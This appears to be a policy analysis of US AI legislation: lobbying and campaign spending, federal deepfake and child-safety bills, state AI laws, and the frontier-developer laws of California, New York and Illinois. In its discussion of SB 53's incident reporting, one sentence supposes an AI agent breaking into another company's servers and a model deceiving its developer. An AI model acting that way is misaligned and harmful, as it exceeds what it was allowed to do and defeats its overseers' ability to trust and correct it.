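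Taking AI money may have become a liability. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaign ads criticized technology companies or called for holding them accountable. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran two ads that mentioned Big Tech. One 2026 ad attacked Buckhout over support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and has an interest in making this message look popular, and many of the ads were about the cost of living or data centers, not AI safeguards. But campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

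The election results can't show whether the money discouraged members from sponsoring bills. It didn't discourage the most visible members, Trahan and Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost. But if another member saw $8.1 million go into attacking Bores and quietly dropped the idea of an audit bill, there would be no public record of that decision.

### State capitals have lobbyists too

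Lobbying alone probably doesn't explain why AI safeguards stall in Congress but spread through the states, because organizations also spend heavily on lobbying in the states. They spend roughly half a billion dollars a year lobbying California's state government and more than $300 million lobbying state and local government in New York. Federal lobbying totaled $5.33 billion in 2025, or around $15 per U.S. resident, and spending per resident is similar in California and New York. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, not just AI.

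California and New York passed laws on frontier developers anyway. The totals don't show how hard companies lobbied on those bills, but they certainly tried to influence them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that Anthropic supported. Lobbying may have affected what the law required without preventing one from passing. Lawmakers also weakened several other state bills before passing them.

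The industry has spent on state elections too. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were trying to influence the outcome. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state candidates friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cited The New York Times. Its committees started spending in Texas and Illinois, but Illinois legislators approved the audit law almost unanimously in May.

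A lobbying explanation fits this evidence only if the effect of lobbying depends on the institution. The same company might stop a bill in Congress, where a single committee chair or 41 senators can block it, but only soften a similar one in the Illinois legislature. Lobbying would then work by exploiting obstacles that Congress already has.

### Do lobbyists block AI safeguards?

Tanglis and O'Grady wrote that the surge in corporate lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." Their figures show the surge, but they didn't compare bills that companies opposed with bills that they left alone. The timing doesn't settle whether lobbying blocked regulation either. Congress also passed no major safeguards from 2020 through 2022, when AI lobbying was flat, but few voters were asking for any then.

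The industry is divided, which weakens the claim. Public First outspent Leading the Future in the Bores race, and POGO noted that some companies favor more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he complained in POGO's article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most corporate lobbying probably pushes toward lighter rules, but sponsors of a bill can usually find at least one large company to support it.

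A company that supports regulation in general may still oppose particular bills. A frontier developer could sincerely want federal safety reports and also want them to replace Illinois's audits. Another might support audits partly because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. Disagreements among companies can give a committee chair a reason to wait, because any version of the bill will upset some of them.

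The industry's own requests are a good test of whether it gets what it pays for. Overriding state AI rules was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), but the Senate still stripped the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget package that July. If money simply bought results, the moratorium should have become law. The outcome fits the findings of Baumgartner and colleagues much better, because here the industry was the side that needed Congress to act.

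Lobbying probably helps keep federal safeguards from passing, mainly by making Congress less likely to act. The size of its effect is unclear. Gilens and Page found that organized interests had a substantial effect on policy, but their data end in 2002 and cover few issues like AI. Many safeguards would have stalled even without lobbying, for the same reasons that the veterans' benefits bill stalled despite broad support in both parties.

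Better disclosure would make the question easier to answer. Iowa requires lobbyists to declare whether their clients are for, against or undecided on a bill. If Congress required the same, researchers could compare AI bills that companies opposed with bills they didn't oppose that had similar subjects and levels of public support. If the opposed bills died in committee much more often, that would be strong evidence that lobbying stopped them, especially if the same companies had failed to stop similar bills in the states.

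Researchers would still have to separate the effect of lobbying from its causes. Companies choose to oppose the most demanding bills, which might fail anyway because members have doubts about them. Meeting records would help by showing whether a chair lost interest before or after hearing from a company.

The change of party control in January 2027 will provide some evidence even without new disclosure rules, because the committee chairs will change while the companies keep most of their lobbyists. The most informative case would be a chair who supported audits while in the minority and stops supporting them after taking over the committee.

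## Why did one federal deepfake law pass while similar bills stalled?

When an AI bill fails, it is usually hard to tell whether lobbyists, committee chairs or party leaders were responsible. A few recent bills are easier to compare because they dealt with related harms, had sponsors from both parties and reached Congress within a few years of each other. The Senate passed three of them with almost no dissent, but only the Take It Down Act, on sexual deepfakes, became law. The other two were the DEFIANCE Act, also on sexual deepfakes, and the Kids Online Safety Act, mostly on social media.

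### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photos of her and several friends into fake nudes, which spread on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Snapchat removed them only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz of Texas contacted the company.

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December. House leaders added it to a year-end spending bill, then dropped it along with much else after Elon Musk and President-elect Donald Trump attacked the package. The Take It Down Act expired a few weeks later.

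The second attempt took four months. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again in February. In March, Melania Trump met with Berry and other victims at the Capitol, and Berry was her guest when President Trump addressed Congress. He promoted the bill in his speech and said he would use it himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was, according to the American Action Forum's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led the bill in the House.

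The House passed the Take It Down Act under suspension of the rules on April 28, 2025, and Trump signed it on May 19. The vote was 409 to 2, and more than 100 organizations, including Microsoft, had endorsed the bill, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison voted no, and Massie called the bill a slippery slope.

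The law makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" made with AI or other software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), for an image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. For an image of a minor, they must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

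The law also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid written request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Under this rule, Berry's mother could have sent Snapchat a signed notice and expected the pictures to be gone within two days.

Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the rule that day, after sending reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X. It also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The FTC has also drafted a warning letter for "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes.

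Courts may find that the law covers less than its sponsors intended. Its criminal section names digital forgeries separately, but its removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service noted that a judge could therefore conclude that platforms have to remove real photos but not AI fakes, although it also gave good reasons to read the law the other way. The law also doesn't define "publish", so sending a fake nude to one friend in a direct message might not count as publishing it.

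### Free-speech objections

Critics accept that fake nudes do harm. They object mainly to the 48-hour rule, because a platform can face a fine for leaving an image up by mistake, while the law protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Suppose a newspaper posts a photograph of a naked protester and someone who dislikes the protest files a complaint. The platform has two days to decide, and deleting the photo is the safer choice. The law gives the newspaper no procedure for contesting the removal.

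*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted trouble for any online service that hosts other people's content and called the technology industry's "overwhelming" support for the act shortsighted. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to criminalize nonconsensual intimate images, also warned that the act's removal rule invited false complaints and selective enforcement. In March 2025 Trump had fired the FTC's two Democrats, leaving only Republican commissioners to enforce the rule.

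Supporters replied that the law serves a compelling interest and that the images have little expressive value. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, argued that the bill was narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. This argument is stronger for the criminal ban, where a prosecutor must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt, than for the removal rule, where a company decides within two days without a judge's review.

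These objections might well have stopped the bill in the Senate, but no senator used them to block unanimous consent.

### A bill at the Speaker's desk

The Take It Down Act doesn't let victims sue the person who made the fake. Since 2022 federal law has allowed people to sue over real intimate images shared without their consent, but it doesn't say whether AI fakes count. The DEFIANCE Act would make clear that victims can sue over fakes too. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a website's guide to the bill, they could sue anyone who knowingly made, shared or requested a sexual deepfake of them without consent. They could collect $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involved sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A girl in Berry's position would no longer have to rely on a prosecutor to bring a case.

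Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on June 12, 2024. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3696* (2024). Lummis supported the bill's aim but feared that it would expose platforms to lawsuits over images they didn't know they were hosting, and she preferred the Cruz-Klobuchar bill. Durbin replied that platforms faced no liability. The text he read applied to people who knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the victim hadn't consented, and a platform unaware of an image would rarely meet that standard.

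The objection lasted only about six weeks. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on July 23, and two days later one supporter told colleagues he hoped the House would act quickly (Congressional Record, 2024), but the House never voted on the bill.

Durbin tried again on January 13, 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, had produced large numbers of sexual images of real people. Nobody objected, and the Senate passed the bill, according to his office's *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images*. Nine days later, the House sponsors, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, held a press conference with Paris Hilton to ask for a vote, as described in *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push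 for House vote* (2026) reported that Hilton asked again on November 17. As of December 2, the House still hadn't voted.

Four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders didn't want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible 2028 presidential run, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez gave much the same explanation in DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026). She and the four unnamed people all want the bill to pass, so they have a reason to embarrass the leaders, but no Republican leader has offered a better explanation. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but had no plans to act on it. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported it but wasn't sure where it stood in committee, according to Wheeler's *Republicans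 Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*.

Speaker Johnson can bring the DEFIANCE Act to a vote without Jordan's committee. The committee has the House version, but the version the Senate passed is being held at the desk in the House without a referral. Johnson could call it up under suspension of the rules, and a two-thirds vote would send it straight to Trump. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, therefore blames the delay on Johnson alone.

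The 2028 election can't be the only reason the bill stalled, because House Republicans also ignored it in 2024. Some may think the Take It Down Act has dealt with the problem, and others may share Lummis's worry about lawsuits, but neither group has had to say so. Semblen, which classifies members only by their own statements, found 8 supporters, no opponents and 525 members with no stated position. Its count of supporters leaves out most of the nearly 60 House cosponsors.

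### Performers, social media and chatbots

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control AI copies of their voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Salazar and Dean lead the bill in the House, as they did the Take It Down Act, and Klobuchar is again a Senate sponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, 2026 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026).

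The NO FAKES Act would require more of companies than the Take It Down Act does. They could owe up to $750,000 for each work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Deciding whether a clip is an illegal replica or a legal parody is also harder than recognizing a nude image. Record companies, the actors' union, YouTube and OpenAI support the bill, while internet-freedom groups and some technology trade associations oppose it. The 2025 version would also have overridden most new state laws on digital replicas, which the Take It Down Act did not need to do.

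The Kids Online Safety Act has come closer to passing. The Senate version centers on a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to keep their design from contributing to harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. After the Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in 2024, President Biden urged the House to send it to him. Johnson said he liked the principle but had problems with the details, and he never scheduled a vote.

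The House passed its children's safety package, the KIDS Act, by an overwhelming margin on June 29, 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). The package includes a revised Kids Online Safety Act, but the two chambers disagree over the duty of care (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). Richard Blumenthal, the bill's Democratic sponsor in the Senate, had already called the House text "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). By then the House had stopped refusing to vote, and the obstacle was disagreement over how strict the law should be.

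Some opponents wanted neither version. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney (2026) argued in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* that the House package would control what Americans browse and the private messages they send. Several senators found the same package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A compromise that satisfied those senators would strengthen McKinney's objection.

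The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, deals with AI more directly. It followed a Senate hearing at which parents described teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Companies would have to check users' ages, and couldn't offer companion chatbots to minors. It hadn't become law by December 2026, and by then it had competition:

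- In June 2026 John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parents' control over chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- In July Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).
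- The proposals that the Senate committee approved alongside the Kids Online Safety Act in August also covered chatbots.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposed age checks and blanket bans, arguing that they hadn't worked for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose preferred parental controls and narrower safeguards. The paper's publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank partly funded by technology companies, but the argument isn't just an excuse for inaction. The think tank also praised the DEFIANCE Act because it targets the people who make and spread deepfake images, not the platforms.

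Senators agree that chatbots can hurt children but disagree about the remedy, so they don't have a finished proposal in Kingdon's sense. Cruz and Klobuchar, by contrast, had a single text for their deepfake bill in 2025, and the Senate had already approved it.

### Election deepfakes

Klobuchar also led three bills on AI in elections, which the Senate Rules Committee approved in May 2024. One would have banned deceptive AI-made recordings of federal candidates, and another would have required labels on political ads largely generated by AI. The committee approved both by votes of 9 to 2. It voted 11 to 0 for the third, which would have required a federal agency to write voluntary guidelines for election officials.

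Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, thought the bills would give politicians another way to take down speech they disliked. The objection has more force against these bills than against the Take It Down Act, because courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and a federal judge has struck down a California law on election deepfakes. The November election was also six months away, so each party could ask which candidates the rules would help. That summer, Republicans blocked Klobuchar's attempt to pass the stricter bills by unanimous consent.

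The bill on voluntary guidelines restricted nobody's speech, imposed nothing on companies and had no opponents in committee, but the Senate never voted on it. Even an unopposed bill can fail if no leader considers it worth the time. All three bills expired in January 2025. Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced the ban on deceptive recordings that year, but it hadn't become law by December 2026.

### Which differences mattered?

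| Bill | Main committees | Organized opponents | Preemption dispute | New liability for companies | White House champion | Last major action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce | Digital rights groups | None | Fines for late removal | Melania Trump | Became law in May 2025; FTC enforcement since May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Judiciary in both chambers | Hardly any | None; state laws at least as protective stay | Very little; aimed at makers and sharers | None | Passed the Senate in January 2026; no House vote |
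| NO FAKES Act | Judiciary in both chambers | Digital rights groups, some technology trade groups | Yes | Up to $750,000 per work | None | Senate committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Election deepfake bills | Senate Rules | Some Republican senators, free-speech groups | Minor | Little; aimed mainly at people behind the ads | None | Senate committee approved them in May 2024; expired |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce | Technology trade groups, civil liberties groups | Yes, over the House text | Duty of care in the Senate text | Biden, in 2024 | House passed its version in June 2026; Senate committee approved another in August |
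| GUARD Act | Senate Judiciary | Technology groups, critics of age checks | Minor | Age checks and a ban on companion chatbots for minors | None | Introduced in October 2025; not law |

Bipartisan support, an easy Senate vote and committee assignment don't explain why the Take It Down Act became law while the other bills stalled. All of the bills had support from both parties, and the Take It Down Act and the Kids Online Safety Act went to the same committees. No bill in the table that belongs to the Judiciary committees has become law, but the Senate's DEFIANCE Act is still pending even though it no longer needs Jordan's committee.

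Company liability doesn't explain the difference well. The Take It Down Act passed even though it imposes fines on platforms, while the DEFIANCE Act stalled even though it hardly affects them. The kind of duty a bill imposes on platforms may matter more than whether it imposes one. A platform can comply with the Take It Down Act by deleting an image after a complaint, and it loses little by deleting too much. A duty of care is open-ended, and NO FAKES would make platforms look for violations themselves. That might explain why large technology companies endorsed the Take It Down Act, and why that law's House sponsors found NO FAKES harder to pass.

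Company opposition can't explain why the DEFIANCE Act stalled, though. OpenAI wants the House to pass it, and no major company has led a public campaign against it. Lobbying might have affected the bill in ways that disclosures don't show, but there is little reason to assume so when leaders had a political motive to hold it.

Support from the White House fits the record better as an explanation, provided that it comes from the House leaders' own party. Melania Trump's support gave Republican leaders a reason to schedule a vote on the Take It Down Act and let their party share the credit. Biden's support for the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 gave them no such incentive, and a vote on the DEFIANCE Act would have given credit to a prominent Democrat. The Take It Down Act also had a powerful Republican sponsor in Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee by 2025.

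House leaders apparently held back the DEFIANCE Act even though most of their own members would have supported it, which suggests that they block bills for more reasons than the one Cox and McCubbins emphasize. The Senate was the easier chamber for that bill and for the Kids Online Safety Act, but this could easily be different for rules on frontier developers, on which neither chamber has voted.

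The most plausible explanation is that a bill passes only when the two chambers agree on a text and House leaders have a reason to spend time on it. The Take It Down Act met both conditions in 2025. The Senate has accepted the DEFIANCE Act's text, but House leaders lack interest in it. House leaders have been interested in the Kids Online Safety Act since 2026, but the chambers haven't agreed on a text. It isn't yet clear that NO FAKES or the chatbot bills meet either condition.

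Six cases with one success can't prove this explanation. Any feature unique to the Take It Down Act will look like a cause, even one that probably didn't matter, such as having the only lead sponsor from Texas. The first lady may also have chosen a bill that was already likely to pass, in which case her support mattered less than it seems. Comparing the bill's two attempts gives stronger evidence because its text barely changed, but the second attempt coincided with a new president, a Republican Senate and a full two-year calendar, so their effects are hard to separate.

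If the House adjourns without voting on the DEFIANCE Act and its sponsors have to try again under a Democratic Speaker, it will be easier to judge why the bill stalled. If the House then passes it within a few months, the previous leaders' reluctance to help Ocasio-Cortez becomes a more convincing explanation. If Democratic leaders also leave it off the schedule, the problem is probably the bill itself or competition for floor time.

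## What have the states passed, and how strong are the laws?

Almost every state had a deepfake law while the DEFIANCE Act was waiting for a House vote. Senators considered bills that mentioned deepfakes in 2018, a year before state lawmakers introduced any, according to *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, a tracker from the online political encyclopedia Ballotpedia. But California, Texas and Virginia enacted deepfake laws in 2019, as Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025) found in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*. Virginia extended its ban on sharing nude photos without consent to cover fakes. Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive video of a candidate in the 30 days before an election, and California passed laws on both subjects. Congress passed the Take It Down Act six years later.

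In January 2025, 32 states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 21 had laws on political ones. A year later the totals were 46 and 28. By July 2026, 31 states had passed laws on election deepfakes (MultiState, *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*), and 49 had at least one deepfake law of some kind (Ryan 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*).

Protection is less even than the total of 46 suggests. Ballotpedia counts a state if its law covers either sexual images of children or intimate images of adults, and only 18 states had laws on both. One state may treat posting a fake nude of a 30-year-old former girlfriend as a crime, while a neighboring state's only law on sexual deepfakes protects children. Until Congress acted in 2025, an adult victim in the second state might have had no deepfake law to rely on.

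Some newer laws put duties on companies as well as on the people who make the images. Texas requires websites and AI apps that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request. Minnesota went further in 2026 and banned online services from offering "nudify" tools, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026). An app like the one Elliston Berry's classmate used would break that law.

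### Counting the AI laws

Deepfake legislation is only part of the total. MultiState, which tracks state legislation for business clients, publishes the most widely quoted count of AI bills in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, published another count in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, estimated the number of new bills in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index has a count for 2023.

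| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 (MultiState) | 49 (Stanford) |
| 2024 | 635 (MultiState) | 99 (MultiState); 131 (Stanford) |
| 2025 | 1,208 (MultiState) | 144 (MultiState); 159 (Brennen) |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 (Engine) | 109 by July 1 (Brennen) |

The counts differ mostly because each organization defines an AI law differently. MultiState includes laws on self-driving cars and facial recognition, study commissions and budget items, so a grant for AI tutoring in schools can count as much as a safety law. Brennen counts laws on data centers separately. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) tracked its own selection of bills and found that about 9 percent became law. Most of those laws concerned government use of AI or state investment. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the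 2025 total at roughly 100 laws in 38 states.

Hayden's figure of 136 laws out of 1,136 bills comes from a tally MultiState published in November 2025, before New York and a few other states had finished for the year. The final count was 144 of 1,208. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gives the success rate as 10 percent, but both counts work out to about 12 percent.

Even with comparable counts, dividing laws enacted by bills introduced gives only an approximate success rate. New York lawmakers often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, which MultiState counts as two bills introduced but one law enacted, so a proposal that becomes law has a success rate of 50 percent. Many states also let bills carry over from the first year of a session to the second, so some bills that appeared to fail in 2025 could still pass in 2026. Dividing Brennen's 109 laws by Engine's 1,500 bills,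 which gives about 7 percent, would be misleading because Brennen's count covers only half a year and Engine's list of bills is much broader.

MultiState estimates that fewer than 15 percent of all state bills become law, so AI bills seem to do about as well as bills on other subjects. States also reject many popular ideas. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists seven Illinois consumer-protection bills on AI that had failed by August, including one on companion chatbots. The same legislature passed the audit law that spring.

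Most of the laws that pass require little of AI companies. Of the 144 laws from 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 covered only the government's own use of AI, and 27 imposed no duties on anyone. Only 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and most of those applied to a single industry or use, such as nursing or food delivery.

### Which states passed them?

By July 1, 2026, 61 percent of states with a Republican trifecta had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 69 percent of states with a Democratic one, according to Brennen. In a trifecta, one party controls the governorship and both legislative chambers. Republicans had 23 trifectas and Democrats 16, so these shares amount to 14 Republican and 11 Democratic states.

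The small gap between the parties may come from when legislatures meet and governors sign bills. Texas, Montana and North Dakota, all Republican trifectas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Without them, the Republican share is 14 of 20, or 70 percent. California, a Democratic trifecta, had not enacted an AI law by July, but its governor signed many in September.

The number of states enacting AI laws fell from 39 by July 2025 to 29 by July 2026. Federal pressure on the states may have contributed, as Brennen suggested. But four legislatures, including Nevada's, don't hold regular sessions in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four states in the ten-state drop. Also, 10 of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session.

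Republican and Democratic states increasingly pass laws on the same subjects. At least six states, including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, restricted health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026. Rules for frontier developers are the main exception, since Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states with such laws.

### Companion chatbots

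Companion chatbots are programs designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Only California and New York passed laws on them in 2025. Brennen counted eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control that passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026. MultiState counted 12 states by late June, including the two from 2025, apparently because it used a stricter definition.

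California's 2025 law, SB 243, became a model for many of the others. A company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it's a person. It must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, remind children every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexual content involving minors. The law exempts customer service bots and voice assistants.

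States disagree about how much more to require. Republican bills are more likely to demand strong age checks and parental supervision, according to Brennen. Oregon lets individuals sue companies, so they can enforce the law without waiting for a busy attorney general. Engine warned that this would expose small firms to bad-faith claims.

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which made California's rules much stricter. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires companion chatbot companies to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child safety audits. The law also adds age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a harsher bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could be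 confident that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms.

### Three laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the FRONTIER Act also uses. Its heaviest duties apply only if the company's yearly revenue is above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
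- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

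SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. A developer has to describe how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but the state doesn't set the limit. A developer can therefore comply by making modest promises and keeping them.

The law covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and caused $20 million in damage but injured nobody, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that pointed to a growing catastrophic risk.

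New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which enacted them in 2026. Gluck noted in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the changes brought the act closer to California's law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

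The Illinois law, SB 315, includes much the same duties to publish and report, but unlike the others it also requires yearly audits, starting in January 2028. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test for biological weapons it had promised to run, but not that a test it ran was too easy.

Other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers but doesn't require risk assessments or audits. Virginia ordered a study of independent organizations that could verify the safety of AI systems. California passed two bills in 2026 that would create such organizations and require AI auditors to register by 2029, and Newsom ordered officials to prepare the framework for the organizations by May 2027, MultiState reported.

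### What the sponsors gave up

California and New York started with stricter bills. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and fined companies in proportion to the cost of the computing used to train their models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

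| Bill or law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Yes | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 72 hours | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation by a company that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The fine may matter less than the bad publicity, although a company that committed many violations could owe more.

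The case for the narrower laws is reasonable. Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly because it was too broad and poorly matched to actual risks, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade group. He also wrote in his veto message that a small, specialized model could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argued that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Published frameworks also give legislators evidence they can use to write stricter rules.

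AI bills in California have tended to come back weaker after a veto. Newsom vetoed a bill on automated firing in 2025 and signed a revised version, the No Robo Bosses Act, a year later. The act bars employers from firing someone solely because software recommended it and requires a human to corroborate the software's finding. Newsom also vetoed bills on frontier models and children's chatbots before accepting laws on both subjects.

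Texas's Republican legislature narrowed its bill in the same way. The first version of the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act put many duties on private companies, but the version that passed in 2025 applied most of them only to government agencies. The law still bans using AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate deliberately, but unequal results alone aren't enough to prove a violation.

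### Colorado changes its mind

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered software that makes or influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. Developers and businesses using their software had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by automated systems. They also had to assess their systems and document the risks.

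Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite misgivings and asked legislators to improve it. They couldn't agree on how, so in 2025 they delayed it until June 30, 2026. A company then challenged it in federal court, the Justice Department joined the suit, and the court paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the original law before it took effect, Engine reported. The state Senate had approved the replacement 34 to 1.

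Under the 2024 law, a Denver landlord who used software to help reject a woman's apartment application would have had to manage the risk that the software discriminated, whether or not she complained. SB 189 removes the general duty to prevent discrimination, but she has to be told about the software and can ask for a human to review the decision. Ordinary civil rights law still protects her, though she may find it hard to prove that software treated her unfairly. The new rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce them.

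Colorado's reversal probably discouraged other states. Brennen described a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. New York is a partial exception, because its Senate passed a bill that would require independent audits of high-risk systems and sent it to the Assembly in June. But no state has a law as broad as Colorado's original law.

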